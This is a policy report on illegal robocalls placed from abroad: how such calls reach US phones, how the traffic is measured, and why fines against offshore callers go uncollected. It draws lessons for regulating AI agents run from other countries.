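# Enforcing Rules on AI Agents Run from Abroad: Evidence from Robocalls

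## How illegal calls from abroad reach a phone, and why AI agents raise the same problem

A robocall is a phone call that is dialed by an autodialer (a machine that stores or generates numbers and dials them) or that carries a prerecorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are legal, such as those from schools announcing closures or pharmacies saying that a prescription is ready. Illegal robocalls try to defraud people or sell goods to people who never agreed to hear from the seller. About 90% of all robocalls, legal and illegal together, appear to start inside the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). But the report cites the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive selling, as saying that a significant share of illegal robocalls, and perhaps most, start overseas.

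The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, can both impose fines, but the authorities cannot arrest an offshore caller, or seize or collect the caller's money, without another country's help. AI agents raise much the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling, browsing, buying or running code, with little human direction. Its operator, the person or company that runs it and decides what it is for, can be anywhere with an internet connection. Rules for agents are new, but the United States has regulated automated calls since 1991 and has tried many measures against offshore callers.

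### Call centres in India and a house in Arizona

In early 2019 millions of American phones received a recorded message claiming to be from the "Department of Social Security Administration". It announced legal action over fraud linked to the listener's social security number and gave a number to call back. Anyone who called reached a live fraudster, who kept the victim frightened and on the line until they sent money by gift card, bank wire, cash or cryptocurrency. Gail Ennis, then inspector general of the real Social Security Administration, told Fox News about one impostor scam in which a 75-year-old, harassed by a fake police officer, eventually sent $260,000.

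The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2020) against Nicholas and Natasha Palumbo describes how such calls got into the country. The couple ran a small phone company, TollFreeDeals, from their home in Paradise Valley, Arizona. It took calls from foreign call centres and phone companies and passed them to American phone companies, charging a fee for each call. The company advertised on its website that it specialized in "short call duration traffic". Over 23 days in May and June 2019 it carried more than 720 million calls, of which 59% lasted less than one second, a sign of machines dialling dead numbers and people hanging up at once.

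More than 182 million calls in those two months came from a single company in India. The government estimated that 143 million of them were fraudulent and that about a fifth of those were Social Security impostor calls. A call-blocking company had flagged 79% of the thousand source numbers behind most of the calls, and the government applied that percentage to all 182 million. The estimate is rough because it assumes the flagged numbers called about as often as the others.

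Most of the calls in this case and a companion case came from India, according to a Department of Justice press release. The department sued the Palumbos, who were in Arizona. It had never before asked a court to stop phone companies from taking part in robocall fraud. The allegations did not go to trial. Later in 2020, the court entered a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. The decree did not bind anyone in India, but it permanently barred the couple and their two companies from passing any calls into the US telephone system, as the department then announced.

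### What each phone company knows

The call centre places these calls over VoIP (voice over internet protocol), which uses a broadband connection instead of a dedicated phone line. The call centre's phone company, which puts the call on the network, is called the originating provider. In this case it is foreign, so to reach an American phone it needs a business relationship with a gateway provider, the US company that receives a call directly from abroad and passes it to another US company. TollFreeDeals was a gateway provider. One or more intermediate providers then pass the call along, each automatically choosing the cheapest onward route, until a terminating provider such as AT&T or Verizon rings the victim's phone.

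Every company on this path keeps a record of the call, mainly for billing. According to the complaint, the record contains the date and time, the number dialled, the number that the call claims to come from, the company that handed the call over and the company that received it next. Each company can therefore trace the call back only one step. The terminating provider, for example, knows which intermediate provider delivered the call, but has no record of who delivered it to that provider. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) counts over 1,000 phone companies in the North American network, most of them using VoIP, and notes that the caller's claimed number is the only identifying information that travels from one network to the next. Investigators who want to find the source have to ask each company in turn.

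The gateway provider holds the last record in this chain that an American court can easily demand, and that record shows the name of a foreign company. The company may well know who its customer is, since it bills them, but it has no obligation to tell a US agency.

A phone company can learn little from one call record, but it also sees its traffic as a whole. The Justice Department drew most of its evidence that the Palumbos knew what they were carrying from this broader view. Its complaint cites millions of very short calls, thousands of foreign calls falsely labeled as coming from 911 and similar numbers, dozens of warnings from other phone companies, and large cash deposits that various people around the United States made into the couple's bank accounts on behalf of foreign customers.

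### Faking a number, and paying for the call

Spoofing means making a false number appear as the caller ID. It works because the caller's side supplies the number and the network was not built to check it. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the two main signalling protocols, the sets of messages phone companies use to set up a call. Traditional phone networks use SS7, a design from the 1970s, and VoIP networks use SIP. Neither authenticates the calling number, because people used to assume that only trusted phone companies would connect calls.

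Some spoofing is harmless and legal. A doctor calling from a personal phone can display the surgery's number, and a domestic violence shelter can hide its own. The fraud calls in the Arizona case often displayed the Social Security Administration's main line, a local police department's number or the customer service number of a real business. Blocking a number does not stop a spoofer, who can display a different one on the next call. US regulators later required phone companies to digitally sign caller ID information, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, to combat spoofing.

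Calling is also cheap. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work at the communications company Infobip, point out that nobody pays for an unanswered call. Twilio's *Elastic SIP Trunking pricing* lists answered calls to most of the United States at one cent a minute, and a worked example in RGTN's *The Hidden Costs of Cheap US Voice Termination* (2025), a vendor's blog post, uses wholesale prices of $0.0032 to $0.004. If a million people answer and each listens for 30 seconds, the caller pays for 500,000 minutes, which comes to $5,000 at Twilio's list price or $2,000 at the higher wholesale price. The median loss that victims of phone fraud reported to the FTC in 2025 was $1,835, so three such victims among the million would cover the bill at Twilio's list price.

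The companies in between have had little reason to object. Small VoIP providers earn money on each connected call, even one that is recognisably a scam, as the National Consumer Law Center complained in *Telephone service providers profit from more than a billion scam robocalls* (2022). Prasad and colleagues argue that older rules failed partly because illegal calling is so profitable that far more call centres break the law than regulators and attorneys general have the resources to sue.

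### An AI agent's action, step by step

Agents that do more than answer questions work through other companies' systems. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* describes "action-taking" agents, which use application programming interfaces (APIs) to give instructions to other programs and can also write and run their own code.

Suppose an operator wants an agent to talk American pensioners into paying a fee for a refund that does not exist. The operator writes the goal and chooses a model, the trained AI system that determines each next step. The operator can rent access to a model on a company's servers, or download one and run it privately. The software that carries out those steps runs on a host, usually a rented computer in a data centre. Its requests cross several internet companies' networks to reach a website, a bank or an online calling service. If the agent phones people,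 the calling service passes each call to a phone company, and the call then follows the same path as the Social Security recording.

As in the phone network, each company in this chain sees only part of what is happening. A model company can see the instructions it receives and the account that pays for them, but not everything the operator does with the answers. The host has a customer account and a record of traffic, much of it encrypted. The bank at the far end sees an internet address that belongs to the host or to a relay in front of it, and whatever name the agent typed into a form, which is about as trustworthy as an unsigned caller ID.

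The companies may also be in different countries. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) imagined a firm that wants to swing a neighbouring country's election with AI-written misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum reasoned by analogy with money laundering and ships that fly flags of convenience, and had no real case of an AI company doing this. In 2023 the most capable systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, but Nussbaum expected smaller and cheaper models to spread to people with less to lose.

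AI agents resemble robocalls in that contact is automated and cheap, the operator can stay hidden, and the action passes through a string of companies, some of them within the regulator's reach. Agents may also make the calling business cheaper. In the Social Security scheme, the recording cost almost nothing, but people had to answer the return calls, and an agent that can hold a conversation could do their job. Altwlkany and colleagues observe that speech and translation software already lets callers produce audio in languages they do not understand, and that coding assistants let people who cannot program use cloud calling services.

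AI agents also differ from robocalls in ways that make enforcement easier in some respects and harder in others. A model company can often read what its customer asks for, while a phone company normally doesn't know what callers say. But a foreign call has to enter the country through a gateway provider, which the FCC regulates, and no company at the border has equivalent duties for web requests from foreign hosts. Agents can also do damage without contacting anybody, for instance by introducing a flaw into software.

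International law offers little remedy. Just Security argues that states have a duty, though a contestable one, to take care over the agents that people develop and run on their territory, but it concedes that no central body enforces this duty and that accountability depends on national legal systems. Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology companies help, as they made banks help fight money laundering, but warns that this may not work very well. American regulators have already tried something similar with phone companies.

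### The American rules in order

The main measures, with dates from the Congressional Research Service, are these:

- 20 December 1991: the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) becomes law. It restricts autodialers and calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and for most such calls to mobile phones it demands the recipient's prior consent.
- 22 December 2010: the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 becomes law. It prohibits misleading caller ID where the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.
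- 30 December 2019: the TRACED Act becomes law. It raises penalties, gives the FCC longer to pursue some intentional violations and orders the agency to require caller ID authentication.
- 30 June 2021: the deadline for large phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks. Smaller companies get later dates.
- 2022: the FCC adopts rules for gateway providers, with a signing deadline of 30 June 2023.

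### AI voices under the 1991 statute

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to suggest they skip the state's primary. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months earlier. On 8 February it released a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how existing law applies. The commissioners had adopted the ruling unanimously, according to the FCC's announcement.

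The TCPA restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but defines neither term. In its ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that an AI-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking. It refused any exception for technology that claims to be the equivalent of a live agent. For this it relied on its 2020 decision about soundboards, systems that let a human operator play recorded clips during a call. The statute still covered those calls even though a human chose the clips, and the FCC saw no reason to exempt calls made with software that can respond in conversation.

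An AI agent that calls people with a synthetic voice therefore needs their prior consent, except in emergencies or where a specific exemption applies. It must say at the start of the message who is responsible for the call. If it is selling something, FCC rules also require written consent and a way to opt out of further calls. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a call with a cloned voice is legally a robocall only if the caller also used an autodialer, but under the ruling either one is enough. The ruling doesn't cover an agent that only browses, buys or sends email.

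In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal district courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the TCPA. JD Supra reported that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has since rejected the FCC's requirement that consent to recorded or artificial-voice sales calls be in writing. The core of the FCC's 2024 ruling seems more likely to hold up in court.

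The statute itself requires consent, and TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that AI calls still need it even though courts now defer less to the FCC. In 2023, before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had also said that an artificial voice can originate from artificial intelligence.

Political pressure could also loosen the rule. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The commission invited public comment. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported that a decision could come as soon as late October. By 28 October a spokesperson had told Reuters that the FCC had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (Token Runner, 2026).

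The ruling changed little for callers abroad, since the people behind the Social Security recording were already committing wire fraud. It did make clear that a phone company carrying AI-voiced calls made without the recipient's consent is carrying illegal traffic. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the fake Biden calls, settled a case over the caller ID signing rules by agreeing to pay $1 million and to verify its customers' information more thoroughly.

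## Measuring illegal traffic before and after a rule

Nobody can count illegal robocalls directly. Whether a call is illegal often depends on what the caller said or whether the recipient had agreed to receive it, and a phone company's billing records show neither. Regulators and researchers rely on four indirect measures: complaints from the public, estimates by companies that sell call blocking, honeypots (sets of unused phone numbers that record whatever calls arrive), and tracebacks, in which investigators follow a single call back from company to company. These measures often give conflicting results, sometimes about whether illegal calls are increasing or decreasing.

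### Complaints

The FTC takes complaints about calls that ignore the Do Not Call Registry, a list of people who do not want sales calls. It received 2.12 million in 2023, 2.09 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025, a rise of about 24% in the last year. The FCC keeps a separate and much smaller count. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) sorts its complaints by the part of the law that the caller allegedly broke:

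| Subject of complaint | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autodialed or recorded calls, and junk faxes | 38,657 | 46,189 | 39,436 | 31,042 | 33,137 |
| Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry | 92,043 | 97,677 | 70,753 | 57,917 | 73,028 |
| Technical rules for fax and recorded-voice systems | 27,937 | 28,744 | 19,532 | 14,715 | 24,459 |
| Misleading caller ID | 53,763 | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 |

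The FCC warns that one complaint can appear in this table up to three times, for example if someone reports a recorded sales call with a false caller ID. Adding up the categories therefore overstates the number of complaints. The Congressional Research Service reports about 135,000 complaints about unwanted calls for 2023. The four categories for that year also add up to about 135,000, so its figure may count some complaints more than once.

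Complaint categories don't move together either. Complaints about misleading caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, but complaints about sales calls to registered numbers rose by 26% in 2024. The FTC's own count of Do Not Call complaints fell slightly that year.

Complaints are valuable mainly because they come from real people whom the calls bothered. But most people who get an unwanted call hang up without complaining, and the number who complain can change because of a news story or an easier web form. Many complaints also contain little detail about the call. When Prasad and colleagues looked up complaints about phone numbers that had also called their honeypots, the most common subjects were "other", "dropped call or no message" and no subject. People who complain usually can't tell whether the call came from abroad, and the number they see may be false.

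### Estimates from call-blocking companies

Most of the large robocall counts in news reports come from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. The Congressional Research Service used YouMail's data for its figure of 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 for each person in the country. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026) explains that the company extrapolates from attempted robocalls to its own users.

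This method covers phones that people use, and it produces a new figure every month. However, people who install a blocking app may get more robocalls than others, and outsiders can't check how YouMail scales up its numbers or sorts the calls. Prasad and colleagues make this complaint about industry reports in general, calling them proprietary and opaque. They add that companies have to label calls with very little context, so the accuracy of the labels is hard to judge. TNS, an analytics company that publishes a yearly robocall report for phone companies and regulators, faces the same difficulty.

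YouMail's annual robocall total has stayed between 50 and 55 billion for five years, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to the trade news site Telecompetitor. This total includes legal calls. ConsumerAffairs reported that the robocalls in July 2025 included about 2.6 billion scam or telemarketing calls, 0.98 billion notifications such as school closings, and 0.75 billion payment reminders.

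The number of scam and telemarketing calls has changed much more. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, used YouMail data to put the monthly average at 2.14 billion in 2024 and 2.56 billion in 2025, a rise of 20%. But the 2025 average covers only January to September, and there were fewer calls per month in the autumn. The full-year total was about 29.6 billion, or 2.47 billion a month, about 15% more than in 2024. This matches the rise of "more than 15%" that Murray later gave to Kane (2026), in *Robocalls on the rise, despite efforts to block them*.

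Some official pages describe these calls loosely. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office (2026) calls the 29.6 billion "scam robocalls and texts", while YouMail's chief executive describes nearly 30 billion telemarketing and scam calls. Some telemarketing is legal, so the figure is not a count of illegal calls.

According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), there were 2.13 billion scam and telemarketing calls in July 2026. That is 18% fewer than in July 2025. Total robocalls were almost the same in both months, at about 4.35 billion, so the drop can't be seen from the total alone.

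### Honeypots

A honeypot avoids some of these problems because nobody has a reason to call an unused number. Prasad and colleagues at North Carolina State University presented the most detailed public study of this kind at a 2025 security conference. Their honeypot, the Robocall Observatory, connects a set of internet phone numbers to a system that either declines a call or answers it, says "Hello" and records up to 60 seconds. It received 10,056,650 calls between April 2019 and May 2024 and answered about 2.3 million of them.

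Only about a quarter of the recordings had enough sound to analyze. The researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents how it sounds, then grouped nearly identical recordings into campaigns. They found 43,822 campaigns, averaging about eight calls each. They also used RRAPTOR, a commercial honeypot that plays prompts to keep the caller talking. It received 948,775 calls between January and May 2024.

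The study concludes that robocalls are in long-term decline and that the fall "may range from 25%-50%". An earlier study from the same group, covering 11 months, found a steady rate. The evidence it gives for the decline is a straight line fitted to the Observatory's monthly call volumes, with a slope of minus 127 calls a month. The line accounts for about 23% of the variation between months (R² = 0.227). A similar line fitted to the FTC's daily complaints accounts for almost none of the variation (R² = 0.005).

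The printed slope is too small to produce a fall of 25% or 50%. At 127 calls a month, the line falls by about 7,900 calls over the study's 62 months, or about 5% of the roughly 162,000 calls the Observatory received in an average month. A 25% fall would need a slope of about 750 calls a month, and a 50% fall would need about 1,750.

Other totals in the paper suggest that the slope is wrong and that the fall was real. They imply that the Observatory received roughly 10,500 calls a day up to mid-February 2020, 5,600 a day from then until the end of October 2021, and 3,500 a day after that. This is a fall of about two-thirds between the first period and the last, more than the paper's own range of 25% to 50%. The paper doesn't show how it arrived at that range. The 25% figure may come from the complaints, since their fitted line falls by roughly a quarter.

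The paper also doesn't state how many phone lines the Observatory's honeypot has, so a reader can't work out the calls per line or rule out a change in the number of lines. The fall is good evidence that these lines received fewer calls, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

Even a large honeypot receives only a small part of the traffic. Over more than four years, about 10% of the numbers that called the Observatory also appeared in complaints to the FTC, and only 4.4% of the numbers in the complaints had called the Observatory. The two honeypots also shared few callers. About 3% of RRAPTOR's callers also appeared in the Observatory during the same months. False and short-lived caller IDs explain some of the low overlap. Comparing recordings instead of numbers revealed more overlap, but most campaigns still appeared in only one honeypot.

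Honeypots also miss callers who have learned to avoid them. Some campaigns wait for a reply before they continue and hang up on a system that only says "Hello". RRAPTOR obtained usable audio more often than the Observatory, and in 2024 it collected almost ten times as many callback numbers. If more callers start testing for a live person, a simple honeypot will record fewer scams even if the number of scams stays the same.

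The two honeypots did record similar proportions, such as the share of calls in each language and the share with a digital signature. Honeypots may therefore be more reliable for measuring the mix of calls than for estimating their number.

### Why the trends differ

The Observatory's calls fell until the study ended in May 2024. YouMail's count of scam and telemarketing calls rose by more than 30% in the 18 months to July 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs. These periods overlap by only about five months, so both could be right if a long decline was followed by a rebound. This fits PIRG's previous report, which found that robocalls had fallen by roughly 17% before the increase in 2025 (Public News Service, 2025).

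A rebound can't explain why the two sources differ in the earlier years, though. The Observatory received far fewer calls after late 2021 than before, while YouMail's annual total stayed roughly level. An increase in legal calls may have offset a fall in illegal ones in YouMail's total. Callers may also have stopped dialling numbers that never led to a sale, which would reduce calls to a honeypot but not to people who use their phones. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

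Data from a newer honeypot also appear to conflict with YouMail's for 2025. Nomorobo's *2025 Phone Scam Report* describes a system of 300,000 disused phone lines that received 75.9 million calls that year, or about five per line each week. Scams made up about 15% of these calls, down from over 20% in 2024, according to Nomorobo (2026), which sells call blocking. But Nomorobo counts scams separately from other spam, while the YouMail series combines scams with telemarketing. Many of the calls YouMail recorded in 2025 offered "pre-approved" loans, and Nomorobo may have classed some such calls as spam. In that case, scams could have fallen while unwanted calls as a whole increased.

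### Tracebacks

A traceback can show where a call entered the country, which the other measures usually can't. The Industry Traceback Group, the consortium the FCC designated to run tracebacks in the United States, opens one only if the information comes from a credible source, the traffic appears fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies using the group's limited resources. Phone companies, law enforcement agencies and businesses that scammers impersonate can all suggest calls to trace. The FCC reports that YouMail and Nomorobo can also suggest calls, so tracebacks are not fully independent of the industry estimates.

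Prasad and colleagues report just over 300 tracebacks a month. With more than two billion scam and telemarketing calls a month, this is about one traceback for every seven million calls. The number of tracebacks mostly reflects how many investigations the group can carry out. It could double because the group added staff or a new partner, even if illegal calls had not increased.

Traceback records are more useful for studying the companies that carry the calls. The group identified 275 phone companies in 2024 that it had not seen before, compared with 270 in 2023. A regulator could track this figure to see whether new companies are replacing the ones it shuts down.

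### How most robocalls can be domestic and most illegal ones foreign

The estimate that about 90% of robocalls are domestic can be true even if most illegal ones come from abroad, because legal robocalls are mainly domestic. For example, 100 robocalls might include 90 domestic calls, 6 of them illegal, and 10 foreign calls, 9 of them illegal. Foreign calls would then make up 9 of the 15 illegal calls, or 60%.

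If 10 of every 100 calls are foreign, most illegal calls can be foreign only if fewer than 20 of the 100 are illegal. YouMail classed 49% of robocalls in July 2026 as telemarketing or suspected scams. Either much of that telemarketing is legal, or most illegal calls are domestic, or fewer than 90% of calls are domestic. The 90% figure could be too high because a foreign call that displays an American number can look domestic. The FCC also notes that robocallers in the United States send calls through foreign phone companies to make them harder to trace, so a call that arrives from abroad may come from a robocaller in the United States.

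The effect of a rule aimed at the border is hard to see in total traffic because foreign calls are a small share of it. If foreign calls make up 10% of traffic and a new rule stops 80% of them, total traffic falls by 8%. If the callers replace half of the blocked calls by other routes, the total falls by only 4%.

A change of that size is easy to miss in YouMail's total, which fell by 7.7% between September and October 2025 alone (YouMail, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025*, 2025). To find out whether a border rule works, a regulator needs to count foreign calls separately, or at least count the kinds of scam that mostly come from abroad.

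### Judging a before-and-after claim

On 25 August 2025 the FCC barred 1,203 phone companies from passing calls into the American network. By October YouMail's monthly robocall total was nearly 24% lower than a year earlier. But the decline had begun in the spring, before the FCC acted, and October was the seventh month in a row in which calls decreased. The lower total therefore does not show that the FCC's action reduced calls.

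A comparison group helps with this problem. In an invented example, if calls through the barred companies fell by 40% while similar calls through other companies fell by 25%, the action might account for the 15-percentage-point difference. But robocallers can switch companies. If some moved from the barred companies to those in the comparison group, calls there would fall by less than they otherwise would have, and the action would look more effective than it was.

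Researchers also need to know how long campaigns last when nobody intervenes. Prasad and colleagues found that most campaigns named in letters to gateway providers had stopped by 2024. But in the same honeypot, more than half of the callback numbers that campaigns gave out were in use for less than a day. Some of the named campaigns would probably have ended anyway, so a fair test would compare them with unnamed campaigns of similar age and size.

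The pandemic makes comparisons with 2019 especially difficult. Lockdowns closed call centres around the world a few months after the TRACED Act became law. The Observatory's largest drop came between the periods before and after mid-February 2020, more than a year before the main deadline for signing caller ID. Annual robocall totals from the security vendor ScamVerify also dip in 2020. A researcher who compares 2019 with 2021 could easily credit the law with a fall that the pandemic caused, while one who starts in 2020 could mistake the rise in calls after call centres reopened for a failure of the law.

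The choice of starting month matters in ordinary years too. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) reported a fall of about 15% from the year before. A month later, YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put calls roughly 15% above the low of October 2025. Both figures were correct. Monthly totals can also mislead because months differ in length. The total for February 2026 was 1.3% lower than January's only because February has three fewer days; calls per day rose by about 9%.

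A study that ends three months after a rule takes effect may also record a decrease in calls but miss a later rebound. The Congressional Research Service observes that robocalls often decrease when authorities stop a major scam or introduce a countermeasure, then recover as callers find a way around it, for example by using new numbers.

Some callers switch to text messages, and a rule that moves scams from calls to texts will look successful in any data that count only calls. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* describes a shift from calls to texts since 2021, and Nomorobo suggests that this is one reason for the lower share of scam calls in its honeypot. According to the Congressional Research Service, Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and those scammers most often made contact by text.

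Victims' losses can also rise while calls decrease. People who lost money to scam calls lost an average of $3,690 in the first half of 2025, according to Murray and colleagues, and $3,973 in the first half of 2026, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026). These averages exclude unreported losses, and a few very large losses can raise them. But scammers could do as much damage as before with fewer calls if they choose their targets better.

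## Acting directly against an operator abroad

The most direct response to an illegal call is to punish the person who ordered it. To punish someone in another country, a government needs three separate powers, which international lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe (make a rule that covers the conduct), jurisdiction to adjudicate (try a case about it) and jurisdiction to enforce (arrest, seize or collect). A government can easily have the first two powers without the third.

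For example, American fraud law covered the people in India who ran the Social Security calls, because the victims were in the United States, and an American court could have heard a case against them. But no American officer could enter the call centre. If the callers had stayed away from the trial, the judgment would have been worth only what they owned in the United States, plus whatever an Indian court helped collect.

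International law makes roughly the same distinction. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The court left states much freer to pass laws and hold trials about events abroad.

Courts also rarely collect fines for foreign governments. US chief justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Most American states have a statute that lets their courts enforce foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and penalties. India's code of civil procedure has a similar exclusion. A private victim who wins damages may therefore have a better chance of collecting abroad than a regulator that imposes a fine.

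### A spoofing ban that covers callers abroad

The Truth in Caller ID Act originally applied to "any person within the United States". In 2018 Congress extended it to people abroad who call or text someone in the United States. The FCC's matching rule, published in the Federal Register (2019), took effect on 5 February 2020.

One company, Yaana Technologies, objected that the FCC could not exercise this kind of power over people in other countries. The FCC replied that Congress had expressly granted the power, that the rule covered only communications received in the United States, and that Yaana had not named any treaty the law would break. This is a good defense of the FCC's power to make the rule, but the FCC could offer only cooperation on enforcement. This included a memorandum of understanding with its Canadian counterpart and membership of UCENet, a network of agencies that fight spam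 and phone fraud together. Neither allows the FCC to collect a fine in another country.

The extension was still useful because it gave the authorities a clear violation to cite when asking a foreign police force for help or telling an American phone company to stop carrying someone's calls.

### What the United States has collected

The FCC rarely fines robocallers. It issued eight final fines for robocall and spoofing violations between 2020 and 2024: two in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022, three in 2023 and one in 2024. The three fines in 2023 totaled $421 million, of which almost $300 million was for a scheme selling car warranties. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of that money that year, according to the Congressional Research Service.

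The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2023), an annual report to Congress, states that in 2022 and the first eleven months of 2023 the Justice Department collected nothing on the robocall fines that the FCC had referred to it. The 2025 edition reports that nobody collected anything in 2024 either.

Two cases from 2024 look like exceptions. In one, a court ordered Scott Rhodes, an Idaho resident, to pay a $9.9 million penalty. The Congressional Research Service writes that the Justice Department "recovered" the money that year, but the department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man* announces only the order to pay, and the FCC's figure of zero for 2024 suggests that Rhodes didn't pay that year.

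The Rhodes case was also slow, even though the FCC had identified Rhodes and he lived in the United States, in Idaho and Montana. He made thousands of spoofed calls in 2018, many of them designed to upset people in towns where there had just been a murder. The FCC imposed the fine in January 2021, the Justice Department sued that September, and the court entered judgment in March 2024, more than five years after the calls.

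The other case involved XCast Labs, an internet phone company accused of helping illegal telemarketers. XCast accepted a $10 million penalty in January 2024, but the court suspended it because the company could not pay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit Against Telecommunications Service Provider*. The government had sued under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, so this was not an FCC fine. The order also required XCast to screen its customers and their calls, which probably did more to prevent illegal calls than the suspended penalty.

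The FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines. It has to refer unpaid ones to the Justice Department, which decides whether to go to court. The Congressional Research Service counted nine robocall cases that the FCC referred between 2018 and November 2023, two of which the department actively pursued. The FCC's 2023 report mentions only one lawsuit, against Rhodes. The department often can't find the people who owe the money, or it decides that other cases matter more.

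Most of the people on the FCC's list of referrals lived in the United States, although some used companies registered abroad. The list therefore mainly shows how hard it is to collect fines from US residents. Collecting a fine from an unknown call centre owner in another country would face the same obstacles, and the owner's money would also be out of reach.

Critics say the record proves that American enforcement does not deter anyone. Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government*, a combative article on a trade news site, argues that tracing calls is pointless if the people responsible know they will never be punished. It also points out that the FCC's 2024 report to Congress contained almost no data about 2024. The FCC published those figures a year later.

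The criticism is fair about fines, but fines are only part of enforcement. Some robocallers have gone to prison, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 62 federal cases involving spoofing between 2006 and late 2019, though that is fewer than five a year.

### The Supreme Court on FCC fines

In June 2026 the Supreme Court made clear that nobody has to pay an FCC fine just because the FCC has imposed it. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data, not over robocalls. Both companies paid, then argued that the FCC had violated their constitutional right to a jury trial.

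The U.S. Supreme Court, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, on the ground that its fines are not binding. The process works like this:

1. The FCC sends a notice that sets out the suspected violation and proposes a fine.
2. The accused replies in writing.
3. The FCC decides whether the accused is liable and issues a forfeiture order, which states the amount.
4. The accused can pay and appeal, or do nothing.
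5. If the accused does nothing, the Justice Department has five years from the date of the order to sue. It must then prove the whole case again, to a jury if the accused wants one.

Ignoring the order carries no penalty, and the fine accrues no interest. The FCC also can't hold an unpaid fine against a company in other proceedings, such as a licence application, although it can consider the conduct behind the fine.

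The five-year limit has already expired for four of the fines on the FCC's list, two from 2018 and two from 2020, unless the Justice Department sued in time. In one of these cases, the FCC took more than two years to refer the fine to the department, which left less than three years to sue.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says the ruling may encourage more companies to refuse to pay, though large companies still have reasons to settle because trials are expensive and they worry about their reputations. These concerns matter much less to an offshore robocaller, which can choose not to appear at trial.

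Congress could allow the FCC to go to court itself. A bill from the previous Congress, the FCC Legal Enforcement Act, would have let the agency sue if the Justice Department had not done so within a set period. This would help the FCC collect from American debtors whom the department considers a low priority, but it would not help with money held abroad.

### AI laws that apply to companies abroad

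Lawmakers have given AI rules a similarly long reach. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It also covers systems whose output is used in the EU (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). If a French employer pays a company on another continent to rank job applicants with an AI agent, and uses the resulting list, the Act applies to that company even if the agent runs only on the company's own servers outside Europe. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to stop European firms from avoiding the rules by sending such work abroad.

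The Act probably also covers an offshore agent that talks European pensioners into paying for a fake refund. It bans AI that exploits people's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. But as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse, and many agents fall outside its "high-risk" category, to which most of its detailed duties apply.

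The Act is also meant to give regulators someone in Europe to deal with. Before a company from outside the Union offers a high-risk system there, it must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm established in the Union. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers regulators' questions, and must resign if the company breaks the Act. A similar rule applies to makers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source ones. Importers and distributors also have duties under the Act.

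The representative can be fined for neglecting its own duties, but it doesn't have to pay the foreign company's fines. The arrangement is also not fully in operation, because in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some AI systems and August 2028 for others.

South Korea has a similar requirement in its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Foreign AI companies with no office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if they exceed certain thresholds, such as an average of a million Korean users a day. If the representative breaks the rules it is responsible for, the law treats this as a violation by the company. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

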